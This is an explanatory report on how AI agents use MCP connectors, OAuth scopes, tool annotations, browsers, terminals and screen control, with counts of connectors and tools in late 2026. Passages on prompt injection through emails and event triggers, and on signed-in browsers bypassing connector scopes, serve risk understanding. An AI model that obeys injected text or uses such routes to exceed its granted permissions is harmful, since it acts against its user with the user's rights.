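# AI agents connected to files, terminals and work apps: what connectors let them do, and how the number of connections affects risk

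## How an AI agent uses a connector

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools over several steps. A tool is one named operation, such as "search mail" or "delete file". Tools for an outside service are usually bundled in a connector, an integration that lets the agent read from that service or act in it. A mail connector might offer tools for searching, reading, drafting and sending. OpenAI calls connectors "apps". Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, explains that a model without tools suggests a list of steps and the user has to carry them out, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email.

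In 2023 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins, an early form of connector that let the chatbot call some outside services. A calendar company that wanted to work with several AI products still had to build a separate integration for each. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a service describe its tools once so that any compatible agent can call them. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

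Anthropic opened a directory of connectors for Claude in 2025. In October of that year, OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) announced apps built on MCP from seven partners, including Spotify and Zillow, with a directory to follow. In August 2026, a group of companies including OpenAI and Microsoft published a shared format for plugins. By then, "plugin" no longer meant what it had in 2023, when a ChatGPT plugin was roughly what people now call a connector. A plugin is now a package that can hold several connectors along with written instructions.

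### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has linked a mail account, a file store, a spreadsheet service and Slack, and types, "find the invoice my client emailed, save it to my folder, update the budget sheet and tell the team on Slack."

The model writes text and has no direct contact with these services. The application around it (the ChatGPT or Claude app, called the client in MCP) passes messages to each connector's MCP server, the program that lists the tools and carries out the calls. The outside service usually runs this server.

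The client first requests a list of tools from each server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers this exchange, requires each entry to have a name and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. A plain-language description tells the model what the tool is for. The client adds these entries to the model's context, the text the model uses to generate its next words. Two servers may both offer a tool named "search", so the standard recommends that clients distinguish them, for instance by putting the server's identifier before the name.

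Nobody has programmed a rule that an invoice request starts in the mailbox. The model infers it from the request and the descriptions. A plausible run looks like this, with invented but typical tool names:

| Part of the request | Tool | Inputs the model fills in | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | search_mail | client's name, the word "invoice", a date range | reads |
| Fetch the file | get_attachment | identifier of the message | reads |
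| Save it | create_file | folder, file name, the file | adds a file |
| Update the budget | update_cells | sheet, cell, amount | overwrites a cell |
| Tell the team | post_message | channel, text of the message | sends a message |

In the first row's example, the model writes a short structured passage that names search_mail and gives a value for each input. The client may then show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that action. In Claude, the choices include "Allow once" and "Always allow", and choosing "Always allow" skips the prompt for that tool from then on. The standard says there "should" always be a human able to deny a call, which in such documents means a strong recommendation, not a requirement. This wording dates from the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024).

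Once the call has clearance, the client sends it to the mail server. The server checks the inputs, runs the search in the user's mailbox and returns, say, three messages with their senders, subjects and identifiers. The client adds this result to the context and runs the model again. Now the model has the original request, the tool list and the search results to work from, and it writes the next call. The loop goes on until the model produces an ordinary reply instead of a call. (A real run would probably be longer than the table. The model would have to read the budget sheet to find the right cell, for one thing.)

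The model also has to pass information from one call to the next. MCP has had no sessions since its July 2026 revision, so a server cannot rely on the connection to keep track of earlier calls. The model has to copy the identifier that search_mail returned into the inputs to get_attachment. The server can also report mistakes in the inputs as text. If the model writes a date in the wrong format, for example, it can read the error message, correct the call and try again.

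A server can also pause a call to ask the user for input, such as a missing value or a confirmation. In the Model Context Protocol release notes, the database company Supabase welcomed this as a way to check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

Every call also sends information to the connected app. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may send the app it calls relevant parts of the conversation and, where the settings permit, relevant saved memories. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) adds that an app receives only what the specific request contains. Slack's server therefore receives the text of the Slack message but has no access to the mailbox. If the model copies something from the mailbox into that message, Slack's server receives that too.

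### How the user's account is linked

The mail server needs proof that it may open this user's mailbox. Most connectors get it through OAuth, a web standard that lets one application act in another without receiving the user's password. The user selects "Connect", signs in on the service's own page, and sees a consent screen listing the access the application requests. Each category of access is a permission scope. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* lists files.content.read and files.content.write among Dropbox's scopes for ChatGPT. The scopes for Linear, a project tracker, are "read" and "write".

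If the user approves, an authorization server issues a token, a string of characters that the client presents with every later call. The authorization server may belong to the service or to a separate identity provider. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, the MCP server then checks the token and enforces the scopes. Under MCP's authorization rules, a token works with only one server, and a server must reject tokens meant for another. Slack's server could not use a Slack token to do anything in the mailbox.

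The platform holds the token and does not pass it to the model. Anthropic keeps tokens in an encrypted store and deletes them when the user disconnects. OpenAI also encrypts tokens and keeps them out of prompts, so that an attacker who manipulates the model cannot extract them. This protects well against token theft but does little to prevent misuse of the account, because a manipulated model can still write an ordinary call, and the client will attach the token to it.

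Because the token stands for the user, the agent acts with the user's rights in that service. It can open a colleague's shared folder if the user can, and the service refuses it otherwise. OpenAI presents this as a safeguard, and it is one, because linking an account does not give the agent access to other people's private files. But an ordinary work account often has access to far more than its owner ever looks at.

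What the agent can do in a service is whatever passes all of these limits:

- the tools that the MCP server offers;
- the scopes attached to the token;
- the user's own rights in the service;
- the settings that the user or an administrator has chosen in the AI product.

An agent may be unable to delete a budget sheet that its user is allowed to delete, because the connector has no tool for deleting sheets or because the access token only permits reading.

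Scopes are often the least restrictive of these limits. Under MCP's authorization rules, clients should request only the scopes they need and go back to the user when a later call requires more. Claude requests the scopes that the connector advertises. If the connector advertises none, Claude requests those that the authorization server publishes, which Anthropic acknowledges "may be broader than the connector strictly needs". Users cannot always grant only some of the requested scopes. When ChatGPT shows a message that it needs all requested permissions for a Google app, OpenAI advises users to choose "Select all" on Google's screen.

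Services can and do offer connectors narrower scopes than full access. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* says that connectors require full access to the service, which is too strong as a general statement. It is closer to the truth where the user must approve every permission requested or go without the connector. The campaign group also distinguishes the decision to link an account from the decision to let the agent use a given tool. It worries that people tired of permission screens will tick "always" for the second and forget about it. The settings described in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* concern only the second decision. They determine when ChatGPT may read or act through an account, and changing them does not alter the access that the provider has granted.

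Some connectors work without an individual sign-in. For a custom connector, Anthropic lets certain organisations store a fixed key that all their members share, so the agent has the key's permissions rather than the user's. Anthropic's desktop extensions instead run an MCP server on the user's computer, with the user's permissions on that machine.

### Read, write and destructive tools

A read tool returns information and changes nothing. A write tool creates, changes or sends something. A destructive tool is a write tool that can delete or overwrite data. The first two calls in the invoice errand are reads and the other three are writes. One of those writes, the cell update, is destructive because it replaces whatever the cell held before.

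The developer of the MCP server assigns these labels as optional annotations on the tool's entry. A client can use them to decide when to interrupt the user. For example, it might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without a prompt but show a warning before running a destructive one. Two further annotations indicate whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool reaches external parties. If the developer leaves the annotations out, the standard defaults to the riskiest value for each: the tool can write, can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches external parties.

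The labels are only hints, and their official names include the word "hint". A developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a March post on annotations that the compromise was to keep the hints but require clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also acknowledges that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

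An accurate label can still be a poor guide to how much harm an action could do. Posting to Slack is not destructive in MCP's sense, because it adds a message and removes nothing, but a message with the wrong client's figures causes harm as soon as the team reads it. The cell update is destructive, but anyone can reverse it in seconds if the spreadsheet keeps a version history.

A server can limit an agent more firmly by withholding a tool. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that offers no write tools, so the limit doesn't depend on how the client treats a label. About 17% of the server's users turn that mode on, according to Model Context Protocol.

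### Connectors, plugins and skills

A skill is a set of written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material attached. For the invoice errand, the instructions might be to put invoices in a folder for each year, start file names with the client's name, and enter amounts before tax in the budget sheet. The agent uses connectors to reach the accounts and follows the skill to do the job the way the team likes. A plugin can bundle connectors and skills together.

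Installing a plugin does not by itself give an agent access to a user's account. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says that users must still complete any account authorization, and that installation "cannot bypass provider or workspace permissions". Connectors bundled in Anthropic's plugins likewise work through the account that the user connects. Anthropic's plugins can also include components that run commands on the user's computer when the plugin is active in Claude Code, its coding agent, or in a local session of Cowork, its agent for office work. A plugin without connectors can therefore still widen the agent's action space, the full set of actions it can take.

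Agent Plugins 1.0, the shared format of August 2026, covers only skills and MCP servers. It saves developers work because they previously had to keep a separate manifest, the file that describes the package, for every agent product, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Each product still sets its own permissions, approval prompts and sandboxing (running code in a confined space), and decides whom to trust, according to Kirschner's *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (2026). The same plugin could therefore trigger an approval prompt in one product and run without one in another. Not every vendor had joined by August 2026, when API Evangelist, a site that follows software interfaces, recorded that Anthropic was on neither the steering committee nor the list of compatible products.

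Users can pick a connector from the vendor's directory or add a custom one by pasting the address of its MCP server. Both kinds use the same technology. A directory listing makes a connector more visible and involves some review, but it does not change what the connector's tools can do. Anthropic tests the tools of connectors it labels "Verified", screens those labelled "Community" without examining them in depth, and does not review custom ones. OpenAI does not vet custom MCP apps either, and in business workspaces only owners or administrators can add them.

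Connectors from the same company can give an agent different tools. Anthropic allows a provider to list a connector with cautious defaults and give enterprise customers a separate address, which they can add as a custom connector with elevated permissions.

### Why an email can redirect an agent

Prompt injection is text placed in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, which the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It is possible because instructions and data reach the model as one run of text. By the time the model in the invoice errand chooses where to save the file, its context holds the user's request, tool descriptions written by the connectors' developers, and an email written by someone else. An ordinary mail program displays a message without acting on it, but a language model has no such built-in separation. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions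 from the system and the developer above text found in documents, and reports that this has measurably increased their resistance, but a trained preference can fail in a way that a hard barrier in software does not. According to Model Context Protocol, models "can't reliably tell" a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has hidden in an email or a calendar event. An attacker needs no special access to get text into the context, since anyone who knows the user's address can send an email that mentions an invoice. If the model follows a sentence in that email, it acts with the user's rights in all four services. The session also combines private data, an outsider's text and a way to send information out, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

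## What the main agent products can reach

The main agent products now work through five channels: connectors, local files, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), a browser, and direct control of the screen. The invoice errand needed only connectors. If the client had put the invoice on a web portal with no connector, the agent would have needed a browser. If the budget had been a spreadsheet on the user's laptop, the agent would have needed access to local files.

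### The products in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026 as an agent inside ChatGPT for multi-step jobs, some of which take hours. On the same day, it merged the desktop app for Codex, its coding agent, into the ChatGPT desktop app, where Codex keeps a separate view. OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, and over 1 million were using it for work outside software development. Nearly all of OpenAI's own teams used Work or Codex, according to the same article. In April, OpenAI had reported more than 3 million weekly developers in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026).

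Anthropic's equivalent, Cowork, began in January 2026 as a preview for Mac users on the Max subscription. It ran on the user's Mac in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company started merging Cowork with ordinary chat on 16 September, so that any conversation can turn into an agent task. The merged version became generally available to large organisations in October (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that tasks now run on the company's servers rather than on the user's Mac, and that users cannot run them locally.

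Google brought its agent, Gemini Spark, to the Mac in July 2026. *Google Brings Gemini Spark AI Agent to Mac With Local File Access* (iClarified, 2026) described an agent that automates desktop tasks, works with local files and connects to popular apps, then available only to AI Ultra subscribers. In November Google made its Gemini agent free. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* that it can shop, phone businesses and manage the user's day. A day later, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app* that the Mac app could now control the screen.

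Microsoft adapted Anthropic's Cowork technology for its Copilot assistant. A version was in testing when Cowork left preview in April 2026, according to The Decoder.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. The user installs it on a computer or server, supplies a language model, and sends it tasks through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It has no subscription plans or vendor cloud. According to its documentation in early 2026, tools ran directly on the host machine by default when the owner gave the instructions, and sandboxing was optional.

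### Connectors

A connector gives an agent a set of tools for one service. The agent uses the user's own account, and the tool calls usually run on the service's servers. What the agent can do depends largely on which tools the connector includes, so it can gain actions without gaining a connection. Until July 2026, Claude's Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read. Anthropic then added tools that draft and send email, manage calendar events, change mailbox settings, and create or update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. Teams, Microsoft's chat service, stayed read-only. Someone who linked an account in June could therefore have had many more actions available in August through the same connector. The write tools work only after an administrator consents to the wider permissions and the organisation turns the tools on.

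Administrators can also limit a connector to reading by disabling its write tools for everyone in the organisation, as Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* explains.

The services that connectors reach have become more personal. In late October OpenAI added plugins for iCloud Mail and Calendar to every ChatGPT plan, according to its release notes (*Versioonimärkmed*). The plugins let ChatGPT search the inbox and update calendar events. In November Anthropic began a US trial of Personal Finance, which links bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts so that subscribers can see their balances and ask Claude about them. OpenAI has a comparable feature called ChatGPT Finances.

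ChatGPT can choose which plugin to use, but users can direct it to a particular one by typing "@" and the app's name.

### Local files

File access lets an agent sort a downloads folder, rename a few hundred receipts or build a report from documents that were never in any online service. The agent needs no separate login because it works through the vendor's desktop app, which runs under the user's account on that computer. The main limit is which folders the user has opened to it.

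OpenAI and Anthropic both ask users to choose which folders their agents can use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, ChatGPT Work on the web or a phone cannot directly open files on the user's computer. The desktop app works in folders that the user opens. Claude can read and write only in connected folders. When the desktop app closes, Claude's cloud sessions lose access to the computer but continue with whatever else they can reach.

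The contents of a local file can still leave the user's machine. When Claude opens a local file from a cloud session, Anthropic processes the file on its servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs on the user's machine. This also matters to companies that manage their employees' laptops, because a session running outside the company can reach any connected folder.

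Claude asks before it permanently deletes a file, whatever mode the user has chosen. This helps, but an agent with write access can still save a bad version over a good one. Anthropic recommends keeping backups and giving Claude a dedicated working folder.

### The browser

A browser lets the agent use websites that have no connector, which is most of them. The agent can read pages, click, type and fill in forms. How much it can do on a site depends mainly on whether it is signed in there, and the products handle sign-in differently.

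Claude has had its own browser inside the desktop app since August. By default, this browser doesn't share the user's tabs and logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*. Claude in Chrome, an extension for the user's own browser, acts with the logins already there, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Claude uses the built-in browser unless the user already has the extension, in which case it works in the user's Chrome. Someone who installed the extension a year ago for a small job may therefore give Claude more access by default than a new subscriber does.

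OpenAI also offers a built-in browser on the desktop and a Chrome extension. Its web version can use a browser too, and administrators control that browser's network access.

An agent can bypass the scopes that limit a connector by using a signed-in browser. Suppose a mail connector has permission only to read. If the agent can open the same mailbox in the user's Chrome, it gets the same buttons the user does for sending, deleting and changing settings. The website doesn't show a consent screen, because it treats the agent's clicks as the user's.

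Anthropic warns in *Get started with Claude Cowork* that even if a user sets a connector tool to "Always ask", Claude may get the same information through another tool without asking. An organisation can also use network settings to restrict which sites the code in Claude's cloud environment may contact, but those restrictions do not apply to web search, connectors or Claude in Chrome.

### Why a terminal or screen control is different

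An agent cannot delete a message through a mail connector that has no tool for deleting messages, whatever the model writes. A terminal can appear on the list as a single tool, but it runs any text command the computer accepts. The agent can use it to copy a folder, install a program, download a file or start a script that the model wrote a moment earlier. This lets the agent do almost everything the logged-in account can do on that machine.

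An agent can also reach applications through screen control, in which it receives screenshots and sends back clicks and keystrokes. This lets it use almost any application that a person could, including ones that weren't designed for agents.

A client can ask the user for permission before every call to a tool named "delete file", but it cannot sensibly give one label to a tool that runs commands, because the same tool may list a folder in one call and erase it in the next. A click is harder still to classify, since its effect depends on what is under the pointer. To judge such an action, the user or an automatic check has to understand the particular command or screen.

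Product labels don't always show how open-ended a tool is. A database connector that runs any query the model writes is closer to a terminal than to a calendar connector. A browser is somewhere between the two, because it lets an agent take open-ended actions on any one site but gives it no direct access to the rest of the computer.

Vendors cannot list every permitted command, so they restrict the environment where commands run. Claude runs shell commands, the kind people type in a terminal, in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. This environment lasts for one session and cannot reach the user's home or company network. Almost any command can run there, but the machine holds little of value until the task brings something in. The isolation does not limit other channels, such as connectors, so an agent in that environment can still read the user's email and send a reply.

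Codex can run on the user's computer or in the cloud. The desktop app works with local folders, terminals and developer tools. Codex Cloud runs coding tasks on computers that OpenAI manages, so they continue while the user's machine is asleep. Business workspaces have separate controls for Codex Local and Work Local. If an administrator turns off only Work Local, Codex can still use the terminal on employees' laptops.

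The local MCP servers that some plugins and desktop extensions bundle also run on the user's own computer, outside the vendor's isolated environment.

Screen control can't be confined to such an environment, because its purpose is to use the applications the person already has. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes it as the last resort. Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen only when neither fits, partly because clicking through an app is slower and more prone to error. The feature is off until the user enables it, and Claude asks before using each application. Some apps, including those for trading and cryptocurrency, are blocked by default, and the user can block others.

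These limits are coarse. Permission to use an email app covers whatever Claude clicks there, and a link in a message may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. Screenshots also capture any private information visible on the screen. Anthropic advises against giving Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps this way.

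Claude's screen control asks the user for permission to use each application, but once the user agrees, Claude needs no separate permission to click each button in it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that screen control has no permission checks at all and that a prompt injection could reach any open app, password managers included. This overstates the risk in the current product, though the criticism holds for apps the user has approved. The Alliance suggests that businesses consider disabling the feature until they can approve applications one by one. Anthropic acknowledges on its safety page that screen control lacks the checks that apply to other Cowork tools, and it does not offer the feature on Team or Enterprise plans.

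ChatGPT's version, called Computer Use, also runs in the desktop app and can click, type and move files in the background. Users can include it in a scheduled task.

### Tasks that run while nobody watches

Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Claude's Chrome extension in November 2025 and to Cowork in February 2026. Cowork's scheduled tasks now run in the cloud, even when the user's computer is off. ChatGPT's tasks can run once, repeat, watch for a change, or start when something happens in a connected app.

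OpenAI limits scheduled tasks in ChatGPT by plan. Free and Go accounts can have three active tasks, Plus accounts five, Business and Edu accounts ten, and Pro and Enterprise accounts fifteen, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Free users can run a task at most once a day, while paid plans allow hourly repeats. Tasks triggered by events need at least a Plus subscription. The trigger can be a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel, or activity on a GitHub pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code. A user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day.

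An event trigger lets outsiders influence when an agent runs, whereas a timetable leaves that to the user. With a Gmail trigger, anyone who sends a matching email can start the agent, and the sender also writes the text it will read. Users can narrow the trigger by sender or subject, but a subject filter is weak protection because the sender writes the subject too.

When an unattended task needs approval, ChatGPT pauses it until the user reviews the action. In Claude, a task that reaches a tool set to "Always ask" may wait, or it may finish without using the tool. The user can avoid this by choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs", which gives permission once for every later run. Users have an obvious reason to choose it, because a nightly task that stops at its first write action gets little done.

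Anthropic tells users not to schedule tasks that open sensitive files, send messages or make purchases. OpenAI's launch announcement was less cautious. Its examples included an agent that checks websites and dashboards each morning and sends a report. Linking a financial account to ChatGPT Finances may also create a weekly update task without the user asking for one, though the user can then pause or delete it.

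Both companies have since released agents that look for work without waiting for an instruction. OpenAI introduced "dots" in September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. They are now also available on the Pro, Business Standard and Business Premium plans, and are on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In one of its examples, a dot notices a lower price for a television the user bought recently, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

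Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). This removes one limit of a separate cloud browser, which otherwise starts signed out of the user's accounts. Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature, which Plus users in the US are also getting, still need the user's approval.

Anthropic's counterpart is Claude Duet, a preview that opened in October to US Pro and Max subscribers on a waiting list. It watches the user's connected apps through the day, sends a morning brief and takes on tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens, and a classifier, a model trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones, approves what it does. Anthropic has added a second classifier that checks each message for leaks of sensitive information.

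### Defaults by plan

The subscription price affects which channels an agent has and how often it stops to ask for permission. The table compares ChatGPT and Claude as of early December 2026.

| | ChatGPT Work and Codex | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| **Connectors** | User's account; plugins on web, mobile and desktop | User's account; connectors on web, mobile and desktop |
| **Local files** | Desktop app; folders the user opens | Desktop app; folders the user connects |
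| **Terminal** | Codex, on the user's computer or in OpenAI's cloud | Isolated environment in Anthropic's cloud |
| **Browser** | Built-in on desktop, Chrome extension, or cloud | Built-in by default; user's own Chrome if the extension is in use |
| **Screen control** | Desktop app | Desktop app; off until the user enables it |
| **Free plan** | Work not on web or mobile; no event-triggered tasks | No Cowork |
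| **Paid personal plans** | Work on web and mobile; desktop app asks by default | Auto mode, rolling out as the default |
| **Business plans** | Work on by default in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces; event-triggered tasks there need an administrator to enable them | Team: Auto, rolling out as the default. Enterprise: Manual, except in the Chrome side panel. No screen control on either |

At launch, OpenAI said Work and Codex were available in the desktop app to everyone, including Free users, but according to its current help page, Work is available there only if the user's plan includes it. The desktop app stops to ask the user by default, according to Zapier, a company that sells automation software. On the web and on phones, users who instruct Work by voice must still approve actions with the on-screen controls.

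Users can set each of Claude's connector tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval", "Always ask" or "Blocked". In Manual mode, Claude asks the user before running a tool marked "Needs approval", but in Auto mode it runs the tool without asking unless an automatic check flags the action as risky. Auto is becoming the default for individual subscribers and small teams, though users who last chose Manual keep it for new conversations in that browser or app.

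In Auto mode, setting a tool to "Always allow" removes the automatic check unless the connector's developer has labeled the tool as destructive. That label does not cover tools that only send messages. A "send email" tool set to "Always allow" could therefore run in Auto mode without asking the user or being checked, which leaves one fewer safeguard against a prompt injection that tries to send data out.

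A third mode, Skip, removes both prompts and automatic checks, except for tools set to "Always ask" and the permanent deletion of files. It is not the default on any plan. On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can also turn off Auto, or require new approval in each task for any connector tool that writes data.

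## How many connectors there are and what they allow

At the end of June 2026, ChatGPT's directory held 1,933 connectors and Claude's held 535, according to PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, which tracked both directories for about six weeks. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in alarming numbers. But anyone can count the directory entries, and an independent count of ChatGPT's directory in May was close to PromptArmor's.

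| | ChatGPT, start | ChatGPT, end of June | Claude, start | Claude, end of June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 1,014 | 1,933 | 428 | 535 |
| Tools | 7,148 | 20,214 | 5,905 | 7,750 |
| Average tools per connector | 7.1 | 10.5 | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Connectors with any write tool | 38% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| Share of tools that write | 27.6% | 31.5% | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The first three rows start in early May. The percentages start in mid-May for ChatGPT and late May for Claude. PromptArmor's averages for Claude are slightly higher than its totals imply (7,750 tools across 535 connectors is 14.5 per connector), perhaps because it left out connectors whose tools it could not read.

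PromptArmor recorded what each of 2,517 connectors advertised, including its tools, their inputs and its permission scopes, and looked for changes over time. The two directories held 2,468 connectors at the end of June, and withdrawn listings might explain the difference. The 2,468 total counts a service twice if it appears in both directories, so it overstates how many services the two agents can reach.

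The number of connectors in ChatGPT's directory nearly doubled in about seven weeks, and the number of tools nearly tripled. Most of the new tools came with new connectors. Across both directories, the total rose by about 14,900 tools, while existing connectors gained 1,686. The new connectors in ChatGPT's directory therefore had more tools than the older ones, with roughly 12 or more each, compared with an average of 7 in early May.

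### Why published counts differ

Claude's directory had "over 200" integrations in April 2026, according to an Anthropic figure in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Turns Claude Into a Front Door for Daily Apps*. That figure was badly out of date by June, but *Connectors*, a guide to Claude from Scripps AI Enablement, pointed out that Anthropic had not published a newer one.

Two other counts from about the same time fall between Anthropic's and PromptArmor's. DirJournal's *The Claude Connectors List, Organized by People Who Build Directories (2026)* (2026) has 369 entries for 19 June, up from around 50 at the start of the year. *Awesome Claude Connectors*, a list that volunteers maintain, had 414. Timing can't explain why both are lower than PromptArmor's count, which was already 428 in early May. The counts may come from different views of the directory. For example, some connectors work in Claude but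 not in Claude Code, so filtering by product changes the total.

The counts for ChatGPT differ mostly because they were made on different dates. Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, crawled every app in the public directory on 4 May and found 888, up from 122 in December. Of these, 32 were from OpenAI and 856 from other companies. PromptArmor counted 1,014 from other companies in "early May", but its charts of ChatGPT's tools start on 12 May. If it counted on that date, eight more days of growth at about 130 connectors a week would bring 856 to roughly 1,000.

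Counts also differ because vendors keep renaming their features. When OpenAI renamed its connectors "apps", the new name also covered built-in tools such as file search and deep research, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Directory and Opens Apps SDK in Preview*. A count of "apps" can therefore include features that don't connect to any outside service.

The newest figure for Claude comes from headlines in late September, which put Anthropic's new marketplace at more than 2,000 plugins and connectors. That is nearly four times PromptArmor's June count, but it is not good evidence that Claude's connectors quadrupled over the summer, because a plugin may contain several connectors or none. The marketplace also lists agents and consulting services, as the blogger claudenewsjp (2026) noted in *Claudeを「置き場」にしてしまう発想*. An English post on the same site, *Claude’s marketplace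 push feels more practical than flashy* (claudenews, 2026), warned that such a number "can hide a lot of dead weight".

In September, Keverenge reported more than 4,000 apps for OpenAI's dots, which is the closest figure to a newer count for ChatGPT. At June's pace, ChatGPT's directory would have reached about 3,500 apps by the end of September, so 4,000 is plausible if it refers to the same directory. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT for Sales in November with more than 30 new or expanded partner plugins, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Links ChatGPT for Sales to More Than 20 Business Apps*.

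Directory counts don't include custom connectors, and a user's own list can show the same service twice. If a provider moves its server to a new address, Claude relabels the user's existing connection as custom and shows the directory entry as not installed. A user who then installs that entry has two connections to the service, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### Reading, writing and deleting

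ChatGPT had 20,214 tools at the end of June. Of these, 13,809 could only read data, 3,990 could write data but not delete or overwrite it, and 2,415 were marked as destructive in OpenAI's directory. So nearly a third of the tools could change something, and about one in eight could delete or overwrite data.

All three groups of tools had grown since early May. Destructive tools tripled from 798, other write tools grew 3.2-fold from 1,235, and read-only tools grew 2.7-fold. PromptArmor describes the destructive group as the one that grew most, but its own figures don't support this. The mix shifted towards tools that can write, though less than the totals suggest.

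About 2,100 of Claude's tools could write at the end of June. PromptArmor gives no separate figure for destructive tools. Claude's directory had a smaller share of write tools than ChatGPT's, but a larger share of its connectors had at least one write tool. This is probably because Claude's connectors contain more tools on average.

The number of connectors someone has linked is a weak guide to what their agent can change. More than half of ChatGPT's connectors, about 1,040, had no write tools, so a user could link ten of them and the agent could still only read through them. A single large connector, however, can add many tools that make changes. Google Drive's connector had 47 tools at the end of June, 16 of them marked destructive, and Dropbox's had 24, of which 10 could write and 4 were destructive. The average ChatGPT connector had between one and two destructive tools.

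### The larger supply of public tools

The vendors' directories hold only a small part of what developers have built. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined public MCP servers, which anyone can publish and which programmers often install on their own machines. Stein found 73,338 candidates by searching the code-hosting site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. After removing duplicates, entries that no GitHub user had starred and pages that were not MCP servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

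Stein had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort the tools into three groups by their direct effect:

- Perception tools access and read data, for example by searching the web or querying a database.
- Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts. Calculators and planning aids belong here.
- Action tools change something outside the agent. They edit files, send emails or, in a few cases, steer drones.

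Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time. That is good enough to estimate broad shares, but differences of a few percentage points mean little.

About 51% of the tools were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. The action share is similar to the share of write tools in the two vendors' directories, although Stein used a different method and a much larger, less curated collection.

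Action tools are a minority of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for web browsing. General-purpose servers account for 14% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. Counting a browser tool and a calendar tool equally therefore misses most of this change.

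Stein infers use from these downloads, which come from NPM and PyPI, the main public sources of JavaScript and Python packages, and cover 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The figures count installations, not tool calls. A coding agent that installs the same server on a fresh virtual machine each day can add a download every time, while a person who installs it once and uses it for a year adds one. Stein also assumes that each installation represents one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs a server only to search a database therefore adds to the action total if that server can also edit records.

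The figures leave out ready-made connectors added inside Claude's own app. Stein warns against reading too much into the data, which may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than the 65%, but neither measures what ordinary ChatGPT or Claude users do.

Software and IT tools made up 67% of the published tools, and servers mainly for that work received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together had 18% of the tools and only about 5% of server downloads. The same caution applies here, because programmers are the people most likely to install packages from NPM and PyPI, so the method accounts for some of the software share. When Stein checked against usage figures from Smithery, which also cover servers that run remotely, the software share was lower but still 80%. Claude's directory has a different mix,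 with 139 of the 369 entries in DirJournal's list under "Productivity".

The number of public tools has grown quickly, partly because AI now helps write them. There were about 4,888 in January 2025 and 36 times as many thirteen months later. Over the same period, the share of new servers that showed traces of AI help in their first month rose from 6% to 62%.

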